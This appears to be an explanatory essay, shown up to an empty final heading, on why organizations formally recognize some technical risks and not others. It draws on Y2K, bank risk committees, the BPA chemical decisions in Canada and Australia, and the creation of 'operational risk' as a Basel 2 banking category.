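# How Technical Risks Gain or Fail to Gain Institutional Recognition, and What This Means for Catastrophic AI Risk

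## What it means for an organization to recognize a risk

An organization recognizes a risk when managing it becomes part of ordinary business. Someone has defined the risk, someone is responsible for it, the board of directors receives regular reports on it, neglecting it has consequences, and it affects decisions. Many dangers never reach this stage. Engineers or outside scientists may know about them for years while no executive is responsible for acting on them. Since the 1980s, sociologists and management scholars have studied why organizations address some dangers and not others, and the size of the danger alone does not explain it.

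The United States at the end of the 1990s provides examples of both outcomes. The Year 2000 problem arose because many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so after 31 December 1999 they would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate. There was no full count, but surveys suggest that almost every large American company had a programme to deal with the problem by 1999. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, reported in 1999 that all 19 utility holding companies on its register had a company-wide programme. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported the same of every company that answered a food distributors' survey in December 1998. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending on the problem at an estimated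 $100 billion.

By contrast, most major corporations had no privacy officer in 2000, and the privacy profession's association had about 100 members, as McGrail recalls in *17 years, 30,000 members, and no end in sight*, the association's own account of its history. When the personnel director at Fleet Bank encouraged Agnes Bundy Scanlan to apply to be privacy officer, Scanlan asked what that was. The bank had a privacy policy, but one "that no one paid much attention to".

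Ignorance does not explain such differences. In October 1998 William Dennis, a researcher at a small-business federation, told the Senate Special Committee that a fifth of small American firms did not know about the Year 2000 problem, a fifth were working on it and a fifth planned to. The remaining two-fifths knew about it and intended to do nothing before 2000.

### Hazard, risk and risk category

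A water company keeps chlorine gas in a tank beside its treatment works. The chlorine is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone worries about it. The risk is the possibility of a particular harm, such as a valve failing and the gas drifting over a school. A risk category is the named class under which the company files that risk. Engineers will inspect the valve if the company files the risk under "process safety", but if it goes under "regulatory compliance", lawyers will check the permit, which can be in order even when the valve is corroding.

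Analysts traditionally express a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the loss. If a valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year and a failure would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A 1 in 20 chance of a burst pipe costing $1 million gives the same expected loss. Managers may well treat the two risks differently. Hutter and Power's *Organizational encounters with risk* cites 1987 work by James March and Zur Shapira, who concluded that managers seem to ignore very unlikely outcomes however much is at stake.

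For some dangers, nobody can estimate a probability. *Organizing risk* (Hardy, Maguire and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on how organizations handle risk, therefore defines risk more broadly, as a phenomenon with the potential to do substantial harm, whether or not anyone can estimate how likely the harm is. This definition is more useful for dangers with no track record, because one that required a probability would exclude them.

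Companies categorize risks differently. JPMorgan's 2014 annual report listed thirteen categories, including credit, market, liquidity, model, country, legal and reputational risk (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). A banker who notices a new danger has to fit it into one of these or argue for a new category. Hardy and colleagues stress that not every potential risk comes to be treated as one. People first have to link an object or activity to a harm, which turns it into what sociologists call a risk object.

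### Five signs of recognition

Outsiders cannot see what directors privately worry about, but they can look for five signs that an organization has recognized a risk. These signs serve as a working test for comparing cases. No scholar proposed this exact list, but it is close to what Hardy and colleagues mean by "organizing" a risk, which is setting up systems, procedures and lines of accountability to deal with it.

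1. An agreed definition. People in different departments mean the same thing by the name and can tell which events belong under it.
2. A risk owner with money. An executive or unit answers for the risk and has staff and a budget. A name on an organization chart is not enough.
3. Regular reporting to the board. Directors receive an assessment on a schedule, and not only after an accident.
4. An outside party that can penalize neglect. This may be a regulator, a court, an insurer or a large customer. In the Year 2000 case the SEC brought enforcement actions against brokers and investment advisers that broke its reporting rules.
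5. Decisions that change because of the risk. The company delays a product, spends money it would have kept or turns business away. At large companies Year 2000 work "inhibited progress" on other matters, according to a survey by the consultancy Cap Gemini that appeared in ESJ's *The Final Stretch* (1999).

The last sign is the hardest to fake but also the hardest to observe, because a company seldom records the plan it would have followed otherwise.

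An organization can show some of these signs of recognizing a risk but not others. Suppose a supermarket chain's delivery drivers fall ill in hot weather. Head office has a written definition of heat illness and a safety manager with a budget for water and fans. But the directors never see figures on heat illness, inspectors don't ask about it, and the company doesn't shorten delivery routes in summer.

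A hospital group might have a different problem. Its board receives a report on backup power every quarter because the regulator requires one, and the rating is always green. But each hospital counts different failures, and nobody has the money to replace an old generator.

Suppose the founder of a toy maker with thirty employees reads about lead in paint and drops a cheap supplier the same week. That decision protects children better than a page in a quarterly report would. But because nobody is assigned to manage the risk and no report covers it, the precaution may end when the founder leaves.

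Hutter and Power observe that the risks an organization actually takes may be only loosely connected to the official policy in its risk manuals, and that directors often see risk differently from the staff who carry out their programmes. Sometimes the paperwork is mostly for show, which scholars call symbolic compliance.

### Boards, officers and documents

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive. Directors typically meet only several times a year, so they divide the work among committees. An audit committee oversees the accounts. Some companies also have a risk committee, and the law has required large US banks to have one since the 2010s. The bank's committee must have a chair independent of management, meet at least quarterly and include at least one member with experience in managing risk. Because a board has so little meeting time,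 it is unlikely to discuss a risk that never reaches an agenda.

The chief risk officer is the executive who oversees risk management across the firm. At banks covered by that law, this officer reports to both the chief executive and the risk committee, and supplies the reports the committee uses. The job can involve competing demands. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions", who make sure the bank satisfies its regulators, or "business partners", who help other managers decide which risks are worth taking.

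Enterprise risk management brings every kind of risk into one company-wide process, so that directors can compare a cyberattack with a lawsuit. It usually produces a risk register, a table with a row for each risk. The row for the chlorine tank might read: leak from storage; likelihood 1 out of 5; severity 5 out of 5; owner, head of operations; safeguard, yearly valve inspection; next review, March. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives the tank a score of 5 out of a possible 25, well below the 9 for a nuisance rated 3 on both. Many companies sort their registers by this score, which puts rare disasters near the bottom.

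The scores rest on judgement, although they look like measurements. In *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity*, Bryce, Ashby and Ring (2024) drew on testimony from 30 directors who together represented 62 companies and other organizations. They argue that the directors' roles, the procedures they follow and documents such as the register together shape whether a board sees a risk as a threat, an opportunity or both. A new product, for example, is both.

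Outsiders see little of this, but they can read the annual report, which here means the 10-K that US public companies file with the SEC each year. Its risk factors section describes what could go wrong. Companies must also send shareholders a separate annual report, which is often easier to read. In September 2026 the SEC proposed dropping this requirement on the ground that the 10-K already contains the financial information, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

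Much of what goes into the filing depends on materiality. Under US securities law, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. For the Year 2000 problem, the SEC asked companies to consider material effects on their business, operating results or financial condition. Materiality depends on the size of the company, so a $2 million loss could ruin a small manufacturer but be too small to notice in a large bank's accounts. It also depends on who bears the harm. If chlorine from the tank injured a hundred schoolchildren, the injuries would count mainly through what they cost the company in lawsuits, fines, repairs and lost customers.

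A filing alone is therefore weak evidence of recognition. Companies have reasons to write as little as they can. In 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained of "bare-bones disclosure" and blamed fear of litigation and of losing ground to competitors. Companies can also write a great deal to little effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that American banks' 10-Ks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

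### Recognition is not safety

Those same banks provide the best available test of whether recognition makes anyone safer. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan and colleagues followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared how risk changed at banks that already had both and at banks that had to change. They also compared banks just above a size threshold with banks just below it, which should be similar in most respects except the legal requirement. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price swung from day to day and how much it fell, on average, on the worst 5 percent of trading days.

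They found that the risk committee made no difference to bank risk, and they found weak evidence that a chief risk officer *raised* it. Banks did become less risky after the law passed, but the new committees and officers do not explain the improvement. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reports no evidence that either one affects risk. The finding is firmer for committees than for officers. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in a summary of the work that they could not run the threshold comparison for officers because too few banks had assets near $50 billion.

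*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017) describes how appointing a risk officer might make things worse. Many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and their holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) then soared. The paper suggests two reasons. The new officers sought the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives looked good by that standard. The managers of trading desks also policed their own behaviour less once the bank had appointed someone to do it.

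However, Balasubramanyan and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), which found that banks with a strong and independent risk function had less exposure to large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli scored features such as directors' financial expertise and how often the committee met, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues checked only whether the committee and the officer existed. *Risk governance*, another study of US banks, links board practices for setting "risk appetite", the amount of risk a bank is willing to accept, to both performance and the risk of extreme losses. This association may exist only because well-run banks are more likely to adopt such practices. The findings are compatible, since a capable risk function may help even if the bare legal minimum does nothing. An outsider cannot tell from the five signs alone which of the two a company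 has.

### The trouble with studying successes

Most case histories in this field follow risks that gained recognition. These are easier to study, since an office dedicated to a risk leaves behind budgets, job titles and minutes, while a neglected risk may leave only a few memos. But studying mainly recognized risks makes it hard to establish what causes recognition. Even if every recognized risk had a notorious accident in its past, researchers could not conclude that accidents produce recognition without also counting the notorious accidents that led to little or none.

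The 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, immediately killed more than 3,000 people. Hutter and Power report the view that its long-term impact was "at best ambivalent", with rival explanations unresolved and the site still contaminated some twenty years later. They add that after major rail crashes in Britain, politicians promised that such a thing would never happen again, but the promises often faded.

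There is also less research than the number of books on risk management suggests. Hardy and colleagues searched twenty years of articles in nine leading management journals and found 120 on risk. Only 18 dealt with how organizations organize risk, and most of the others covered technical subjects such as risk preferences and returns.

An apparent failure to recognize a risk may not be one. Hardy and colleagues quote Hervé Corvellec, who pointed out that an organization that has no formal risk management and avoids the word "risk" may still be managing its risks through everyday routines. For example, a ferry crew might never sail in a certain wind, yet have no risk register or risk officer and lack most of the five signs. To call a danger neglected, a researcher has to show that the everyday routines missed it too.

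## How hazards become risks that organizations act on

An organization cannot put anyone in charge of a danger until people agree on what causes it. For decades American officials and carmakers treated road deaths mainly as a problem of bad driving, so the remedies were licences, policing and safety campaigns. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which traced many of the deaths to the design of cars, including steering columns that speared drivers in a crash. The next year Congress gave the federal government the power to set vehicle safety standards, and manufacturers then had to address the steering columns that had been killing drivers for a long time.

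### Linking an object to a harm

The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner explained this kind of change in a 1992 essay on how people construct risk objects. Hardy and Maguire (2020), in *Organizations, risk translation, and the ecology of risks*, quote his definition of risk: an object that people think poses a risk, a harm, and "a linkage alleging some form of causation" between the two. People who want action build the link with experiments, accident counts and lawsuits. Their opponents can deny the harm, dispute the causation or blame a different object. A carmaker might accept that thousands of people die in crashes but blame drunk drivers. Hilgartner pointed out that the choice of object can "redistribute responsibility for risks", because whoever controls the object has to deal with the risk.

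If this theory is right, when critics persuade people that a different object causes a harm, the costs and legal duties should shift to whoever controls that object, even if the number of injuries stays the same. It would count against the theory if spending rose and fell with the number of injuries, regardless of who was winning the argument about causes. The history of road safety fits the theory, but it is a weak test because the case was chosen after the fact.

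Agreement on the risk object and the harm doesn't determine how much an organization will do about the risk. *Managing risk as a duality of harm and benefit* (Bednarek, Chalkias and Jarzabkowski, 2021) studied 35 insurers in seventeen countries. Each insurer's risk object was its own portfolio of policies, which earns premiums in a quiet year but could ruin the company after an earthquake. An insurer can pay a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to take on part of the potential loss. Some insurers bought a lot of reinsurance, while others kept more of the risk because reinsurance cut into their profits. The companies' size and geographic spread only partly explained the difference.

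### Dangers that come with someone to blame

Hilgartner's three parts do not explain why some links persuade people and others fail. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed an explanation in *Risk and Culture* (1982), the founding text of the cultural theory of risk. Any group faces more dangers than it can worry about. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that it chooses to worry about the ones it can use to support its way of life and to blame people it already distrusts.

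Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, retell one of the book's examples. Bad water was a constant danger in fourteenth-century Europe, but it became a political issue only when people began persecuting Jews and accusing them of poisoning the wells. In another example, the Hima people of Uganda believed that cattle would sicken and die if women came into contact with them. Cattle did sometimes fall sick, and the belief helped to keep men's and women's roles apart.

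Douglas and Wildavsky then applied the theory to the American environmental movement. Its groups were voluntary, treated members as equals and had no strong authority, so they struggled to keep members. A danger they could blame on big business and big government gave people a reason to stay. If this explanation is right, the opponents of a technology should come mostly from egalitarian groups that already distrusted large institutions.

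*Public Responses to Technological Risks* (Freudenburg and Pastor, 1992) reviewed studies of communities in conflict over technological risks. The activists in these studies were often angry but rational people who had led fairly conservative private lives before they challenged a company or the state. They often worked with scientists and found them helpful. Support for nuclear power also fell in towns that had nuclear plants and had once favoured them.

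If the theory covers only groups that already fit its description, it cannot explain much about who worries about what. That is the problem with replying that Douglas and Wildavsky were describing environmental organizations and not the neighbours of a waste dump. Tansey and O'Riordan argue that tests of the theory put too much weight on its best-known typology and misread it. The theory's account of blame is more useful for understanding companies, because regulators can fine and lawyers can sue whoever is identifiably to blame for a danger.

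### Competition for attention

Even a well-established link may get no response if people are busy with something else. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), Hilgartner and the sociologist Charles Bosk described the places where people argue about problems, such as legislatures, courts, newspapers and charitable foundations, as public arenas. Each arena has limited capacity. A newspaper has only so many pages, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. Problems compete for this space, and those that get it tend to be dramatic, new and easy to fit into current politics. Success in one arena also helps in the others, since a front-page story can prompt a hearing, which produces more stories.

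A problem can therefore lose attention while remaining just as severe. The number of prominent problems should depend on how much attention is available, and a new problem should usually displace an old one. The theory would be wrong if attention to one danger could grow for years without reducing attention to the others. The Year 2000 problem offers some support, since large companies told Cap Gemini that work on it had delayed other matters, though these were not necessarily other dangers. Organizations can also add capacity, such as by creating a committee, and may do so after a focusing event.

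The management scholar William Ocasio developed a similar idea about how companies work internally in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). Executives can concentrate on only a few issues at a time, and which ones they notice depends on their situation, including the meeting they are in, its agenda and the reports in front of them. The company's rules, job positions and resources determine who attends which meetings and what information reaches them. These also affect which solutions people consider, because a group tends to look for answers it has the power to carry out.

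Suppose a laboratory technician at a food company finds traces of a solvent in a sauce and writes a memo about it. If the memo goes to the weekly quality meeting, the managers there can reject a batch. If it goes to the general counsel, the company may recall the product. Ocasio's theory predicts that the company's response will depend on where the memo is sent.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that mandatory risk committees did not make American banks safer. This counts against a crude version of Ocasio's theory, but the theory itself is compatible with the result, because a committee can exist without receiving useful information or having the power to act on it. A proper test would need the committees' papers and minutes, which banks rarely publish.

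### Two chemicals in Canada

In 2006, the Canadian government set out to assess thousands of industrial chemicals, many of which had been in use for years, under the $816 million Chemicals Management Plan. *Organizing Processes and the Construction of Risk* (Maguire and Hardy, 2013) compares how officials decided whether two of them were risks. One was bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers used in hard plastic baby bottles and the linings of food cans, and the other was vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues whose possible harms were more familiar to regulators. Because the same government assessed both chemicals under the same programme, differences in law or national politics cannot easily explain the results.

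Maguire and Hardy grouped what people did into two patterns. In "normalizing", officials treat a chemical as another case of a known kind. They apply the accepted tests, rely on existing research and established experts, and look for a tolerable level of exposure. In "problematizing", officials still draw on past knowledge but doubt that it is a good guide. They question the standard tests, consider other methods and may give the chemical special treatment.

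Scientists disagreed over how to test BPA, which gave officials a reason for doubt. There was no comparable dispute over vinyl acetate. Toxicologists assume that "the dose makes the poison", meaning that more of a substance does more damage. But BPA can act on the body's hormone system, and some endocrinologists, who study hormones, reported effects at very low doses. Toxicologists replied that these studies used unproven methods and that other laboratories could not repeat the results. Officials who trusted the standard tests would probably have found BPA safe, but those who doubted them could not dismiss the low-dose studies.

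In April 2008 the Canadian government announced that it would list bisphenol A (BPA) as toxic and ban baby bottles made from it. The Government of Canada's *Chemical substances in Batch 2 of the Challenge* shows that officials assessed BPA and vinyl acetate in the same batch. It lists follow-up documents for BPA, but only a final assessment and public comments for vinyl acetate.

The comparison shows how the two decisions came about, but it cannot fully separate the effects of the officials' practices from those of the science. BPA was a harder scientific case, it involved babies, and it attracted far more publicity. Perhaps any careful regulator would question the usual tests when faced with such findings. The pattern also appears outside chemicals. *A Relational Construction of Organizational Risk* (Topal and Gephart, 2025) examines a public hearing in which a company presented a high-risk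 project as normal, while local residents and landowners called it into question.

### One chemical in two countries

Hardy and Maguire's later study comes closer to a test because it follows a single chemical in Canada and Australia, which have similar, centralized systems for regulating chemicals. It covers 1993 to 2013 and draws on interviews, news reports and official documents.

Canadian regulators came to think that their procedures were too slow and might miss the effects of chemicals like BPA. They brought the scientists who assessed risks together with the officials who decided what to do about them. Australian regulators worried instead that media pressure would corrupt a sound procedure. They kept science and policy apart and used traditional tests. In 2010 Australia's consumer regulator reported "no detectable risk to Australian infants".

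Some retailers acted on BPA while scientists still disagreed about its risks. Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian outdoor retailer, stopped selling polycarbonate bottles in December 2007, four months before the government's draft finding, because its members were worried. Walmart's Canadian business and other chains followed. In 2010 Woolworths, Aldi and other Australian retailers agreed to phase out baby bottles containing BPA, even though Australian regulators considered the bottles safe.

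In what Hardy and Maguire call "risk translation", an organization that cannot judge an unfamiliar danger acts on a familiar one that comes with it. A supermarket chain cannot settle a dispute about BPA's effects on hormones, but it knows that worried parents can reduce its sales. Translation leads to action, though the action may suit the familiar risk better than the original one. A "BPA-free" label protects a shop's reputation whether or not the replacement plastic is any safer.

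Chemical manufacturers faced a familiar danger, new regulation. Their international association set up a group with a research budget of $20 million, and the American industry ran websites that presented BPA as safe. Each organization's response put pressure on others. Canadian campaigners helped persuade Canadian shops to withdraw products containing BPA, which encouraged campaigners in Australia. By 2013 several other countries and the European Union had banned BPA in baby bottles.

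The same process can also reduce recognition of a danger. Hardy and Maguire contrast BPA with genetically modified food in the United States, where regulators and seed companies reinforced each other's assurances that the food was safe. Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay removed modified ingredients from their products, but by 2006 nearly 70 percent of supermarket products contained some. An account that explains both outcomes in hindsight would be more convincing if it could also predict which one would occur.

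Hardy and Maguire also argue that organizations work out their interests through translation rather than starting with them. They suggest that BPA manufacturers would have behaved differently if they had seen a threat to their reputation instead of regulation. That may be true, but companies that made money from BPA had an obvious reason to defend it. Ocasio's theory also explains the regulators' behaviour more simply. Canada had a new programme that brought old chemicals to officials' attention, whereas Australia's industrial chemicals agency never selected BPA for priority review.

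### Before, during and after harm

Organizations deal with risk before, during and after harm, which Hardy and colleagues call the prospective, real-time and retrospective modes of organizing risk. In the prospective mode, experts estimate what could go wrong and managers prepare for it. In the real-time mode, staff try to contain a danger that has begun to cause harm. In the retrospective mode, an inquiry or internal review works out what happened and recommends changes.

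The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant involved all three modes. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had not considered a tsunami a significant risk. When one struck that March and knocked out the generators that powered the cooling system, employees had to judge the danger of a meltdown and try to prevent it while their own lives were at risk. Official inquiries followed. Hardy and colleagues describe the modes as a cycle because the lessons of an inquiry can inform the next set of plans.

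Organizations usually rely on past cases at every stage of turning a hazard into a risk they can act on. Risk assessors turn accident records and experiments into probabilities. Emergency planners use the same knowledge to write instructions for staff to follow when something goes wrong. Inquiries combine many witnesses' partial accounts into a single story and draw lessons for similar events. If a danger has never caused harm, assessors have no accident record, planners have no earlier emergency to work from, and nobody has held an inquiry.

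Professional standing adds to the bias. People with data count as experts, while people with other kinds of knowledge struggle to be taken seriously. Coal miners can hear timbers crack before a roof falls, but managers have dismissed such knowledge as old wives' tales. Someone warning about an unprecedented danger has a similar problem, because the warning is based on reasoning rather than a count of past events.

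Experts can estimate the probability of a rare disaster by combining the failure rates of separate parts, but the estimate may be badly wrong. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study concluding that a nuclear power plant was less likely than a falling meteorite to kill the average citizen. Freudenburg and Pastor cite a later comparison of the study's estimates with the record of working reactors, in which every value from the record fell outside the study's 90 percent confidence bands. Accurate bands would have contained about nine in ten of the values.

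Regulators have good reasons to favour dangers with a record of causing harm. Many imagined disasters never happen, and a regulator who took every one seriously would soon run out of staff. For unfamiliar risks, Hardy and colleagues recommend questioning expert models and listening to a wider range of people, but this gives a regulator no clear rule for when to stop. They also doubt that this is easy to do, because officials who invite the public into technical decisions often turn them into "citizen scientists" who have to argue on the experts' terms.

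### Does real danger explain the attention?

A sceptic could say that organizations mostly pay attention to things because they are dangerous. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in 2002, health authorities recognized the threat without twenty years of argument and contained it the following year. Canadian officials also did not condemn every chemical they suspected. Simon Kiss of Wilfrid Laurier University criticized the BPA decision in *Where did all the baby bottles go* (Policy Options, 2015). In a related analysis for Policy Options, he counted 193 substances that the programme had given its highest priority and found that only 22 percent met the legal test for toxicity.

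Kiss nevertheless thinks the government went beyond the evidence on BPA, and attributes the decision to widespread suspicion of chemicals. Health Canada's own experts had written that "at this stage, any risk from BPA is hypothetical". FoodNavigator-USA's *Canada No regulatory follow through on bisphenol A risks confusing consumers* (2011) reported that Health Canada still considered BPA safe at current levels of exposure, three years after the government had called it toxic.

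But a risk that was hypothetical in 2008 may still have been real. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake of BPA that it considers safe by a factor of 20,000. Other agencies, including Germany's risk assessment institute, disagreed with such a large cut.

When scholars say that people "construct" risks, the modest version of the claim is that a hazard can be real and still need people to name it, connect it to a harm and persuade an organization to act. Douglas rejected the reading that hazards are invented, and suggested the phrase "social construal" instead because people have to interpret evidence of any kind.

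A hazard's properties do not fully explain whether organizations act on it. Regulators in Canada and Australia, for example, reached opposite decisions about the same chemical, BPA. Steering columns were deadly before anyone made carmakers responsible for them, so neglect is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Neither case suggests that the hazard was imaginary, but people can invent the link between an object and a harm. Medieval Europeans had good reason to fear their water but no reason to blame Jews for making it unsafe. Recognition is therefore poor evidence that an organization has identified the right cause.

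Real danger still matters, partly because it leaves evidence. The link between a hazard and its harm is hard to deny when many people fall ill within weeks and doctors can trace who infected whom, but much easier to dispute when the harm is slow, scattered or still to come. Even with SARS, officials relied on earlier preparation. When the disease reached Toronto, Ontario's premier declared a health emergency, which set off epidemic routines that hospitals and government offices had in place before SARS appeared.

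## Definition: how operational risk became a category in banking

Banks have long lost money to dishonest staff, broken computers and payments sent to the wrong account. Until the 1990s they mostly managed these dangers separately, with auditors looking for fraud, technicians repairing computers and lawyers handling lawsuits. By 2000 bankers were calling all of them "operational risk", and the subject had its own managers, conferences and weekly newsletter. In *The Invention of Operational Risk*, Michael Power (2003), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, traced how people invented this category for dangers that he agrees already existed.

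### Barings and the leftover risks

Banks already had categories for credit risk, the chance that a borrower will not repay, and market risk, the chance that prices will move against the bank's investments. *OpRisk in Perspective*, a textbook chapter, gives the early definition of operational risk as "every risk that is not market and credit". That definition covered both a forged signature and a failed advertising campaign, so it gave managers little idea what to look for or whom to put in charge.

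Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost £827 million, largely on bets on Japanese share prices. Leeson could hide the losses because he also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades. The bank's internal auditors had warned in 1994 that one person should not do both jobs, but managers let him keep both. Later in 1995, the Japanese bank Daiwa disclosed that a trader in New York had hidden about $1.1 billion in losses over eleven years.

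*OpRisk in Perspective* says that bankers started using the term "operational risk" after Barings failed because they could not classify the loss as either market or credit risk. Power thinks this account gets the order wrong. An American report on internal controls had used the phrase "operations risk" in 1991, and international regulators were already reconsidering their rules when Barings failed. Once regulators had made operational risk a separate category, people retold the stories of Barings and Daiwa as examples of it.

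GlobalCapital's *Operational Risk Measurement and Pricing* reports that huge losses at Barings and Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, drew considerable attention to operational risk even though nobody had agreed on a definition. But operational risk became a category with fixed boundaries only when regulators defined it.

### A definition and a charge

Those regulators belonged to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bankers set up in 1974 to agree on common standards. Its decisions have no legal force (Basel Committee, 2025), so it relies on member countries to write them into their own rules.

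The Committee's main tool is the capital requirement. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and past profits rather than borrowing. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it is unable to repay its depositors. In 1988 the Committee set minimum capital at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Banks complained that the weights were arbitrary, and in 1996 the Committee let them use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for market risk.

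In June 1999 the Committee published the first proposals for a wider reform, known as Basel 2, which included a separate capital charge for operational risk. By 2001 the Committee had defined operational risk as the risk of direct or indirect loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition excluded bad strategic decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The Committee later dropped the words "direct or indirect".

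The Committee first suggested setting the capital charge for operational risk at 20 percent of a bank's existing minimum capital, then cut the figure to 12 percent. For a bank with an existing minimum of $8 billion, this reduced the charge from $1.6 billion to $960 million.

Banks could calculate the charge in three ways. The simplest was to take 15 percent of the bank's average yearly gross income over the previous three years, so a bank that averaged $2 billion had to hold $300 million in capital. The second applied different percentages to different lines of business. The third, the "advanced measurement approaches", let a bank use its own model if its supervisor approved. The Committee wanted banks to move towards the advanced methods over time.

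The $300 million figure is a very poor measure of danger. A bank that lets traders settle their own trades holds the same amount of capital as a bank with the same income that forbids the practice. If a bank's income falls because customers leave after a scandal, its capital charge falls too.

Banks were already appointing people to manage operational risk. Half of the 30 banks the Committee surveyed in 1998 had an operational risk manager independent of the business units. At the Royal Bank of Scotland, the head of group operational risk came to sit alongside the heads of credit and market risk. British banks set up a shared database of losses. Internal auditors, who had relatively low status in the 1980s, began to contribute to senior discussions, and company lawyers began to present their advice as the management of "legal risk".

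The dates make it hard to say how much of this the charge caused. The survey came before the 1999 proposals, and banks did not have to hold the new capital until 2007 at the earliest. Power checked the annual reports of ten large banks and found that eight first mentioned operational risk in 1998 or later, but the sample was not systematic. Banks may have been reacting to Barings, preparing for rules they expected, or both. For *Internal loss data collection implementation*, Bryce, Webb and Adams interviewed five operational risk consultants from one international financial institution and concluded that the operational risk function grew out of internal pressure to add value to the business and the need to comply with Basel 2.

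### Where to draw the boundary

Banks and regulators argued about the definition because it determined who would be responsible for what. If operational risk meant payment errors and computer failures, the technical staff who ran those systems could manage it. If it included what happened at Barings, senior managers also had to answer for it, because they had failed to supervise Leeson. A broad definition also went beyond the remit of any existing department, and one writer quoted by Power said this would mean "lots of stepping on toes".

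Power uses Mary Douglas's work on blame to explain which risks the definition covered. A bank can reasonably blame a middle manager for a security lapse, but not for a change in tax law or for being uncompetitive. Dangers that only a chief executive could answer for tended to be left out. This explains fairly well why strategic risk was excluded, though a simpler reason is that a regulator would struggle to set a capital charge for bad strategy.

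Even with an agreed definition, some losses were hard to classify. Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund, nearly collapsed in 1998 after extreme market movements. Its losses look like market risk, but if the fund failed to test its models against such movements, as critics alleged, that failure was an operational risk. On this view, operational risk managers would have to check the work of market risk managers, who generally had more prestige and better mathematics.

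### Losses that nobody had recorded

A bank needs a record of its losses to calculate a charge from experience, and in 1998 few banks had a useful one. Banks also had to decide what to record. Suppose a clerk sends $50 million to the wrong company, which returns it the next morning. The bank has lost almost nothing, so its accounting system may show nothing unusual, but the same mistake could cost $50 million next time.

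Banks objected that past losses were a poor guide to future losses, because a bank usually tightens its controls after a loss. They argued that good controls should lower a bank's charge. The Committee hesitated to score controls because the scores might not be objective. It replied that better controls would reduce losses in later years, and that banks needed good controls to qualify for the advanced methods.

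Some banks also wanted the capital charge to cover only losses that insurance did not. Regulators gave some credit for insurance in the advanced methods but worried that insurers had too little capital. A single large claim could drive insurers out of the market.

Banks had too little loss data, and sharing it was the obvious solution, but they were reluctant to reveal their losses to competitors. Shared data also undermined the purpose of the advanced methods, which was to match each bank's capital charge to its own risk.

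If reporting a loss raises a department's capital charge, its managers have a reason to hide the loss or record it as credit or market risk. Staff who want a bigger budget have the opposite incentive. Power also found some evidence that banks built their databases around small, fairly frequent losses, such as credit card fraud, because those produced enough data for a model. The databases contained little that would help a bank prevent a collapse like that of Barings, which had helped make operational risk famous.

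### How far rare losses can be measured

Under the final Basel 2 rules, a bank that used its own model had to hold enough capital to cover its operational losses in 999 years out of 1,000. The rules normally required five years of the bank's own loss data. A five-year record has about a 0.5 percent chance of including a one-in-1,000-year loss. If 100 similar banks pool their records, the chance of seeing at least one such loss rises to about 39 percent, but that loss may come from a bank with quite different controls. Modellers could add imagined scenarios and assumptions about the shape of the loss distribution, but the result then depended heavily on those choices. Computer security specialists had faced a similar shortage of data when they tried to calculate annual loss expectancy, the average yearly cost of incidents.

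Some experts thought operational risk could never be modelled mathematically. In *The complete history of operational risk regulation (abridged)*, Haas recalls asking a consultant about building such models at a seminar in 2001. The consultant had just called operational risk the "next big thing", but laughed and said, "that can never be done".

Power describes two attitudes to operational risk figures. "Calculative idealists" wanted the figures to represent real economic costs, as market risk models were supposed to. "Calculative pragmatists" used them to direct managers' attention and did not expect them to be accurate. The Australian bank ANZ, for example, used scorecards to divide capital among its business units. Pragmatists thought internal controls mattered more than the calculation, and one warned that relying on a single number "may itself be an operational risk". Power notes that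 in February 2001, ten months before Enron went bankrupt, its risk officer published an article called "Aiming for a Single Metric".

Both groups distrusted regulators' discretion. An early version of the rules would have let supervisors adjust a bank's own calculation by a factor called gamma, but the Committee withdrew it.

The economist Charles Goodhart had a more basic objection, calling the operational risk charge "partly just a smokescreen". He argued that more sophisticated models of other risks would reduce the capital that banks had to hold, and the new charge would make up the difference. The Committee did want total capital in the banking system to stay about the same. If Goodhart was right, regulators set the charge partly to reach that total. He thought they should have said openly that they were adding a margin for safety.

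### Why executives pay attention to a crude price

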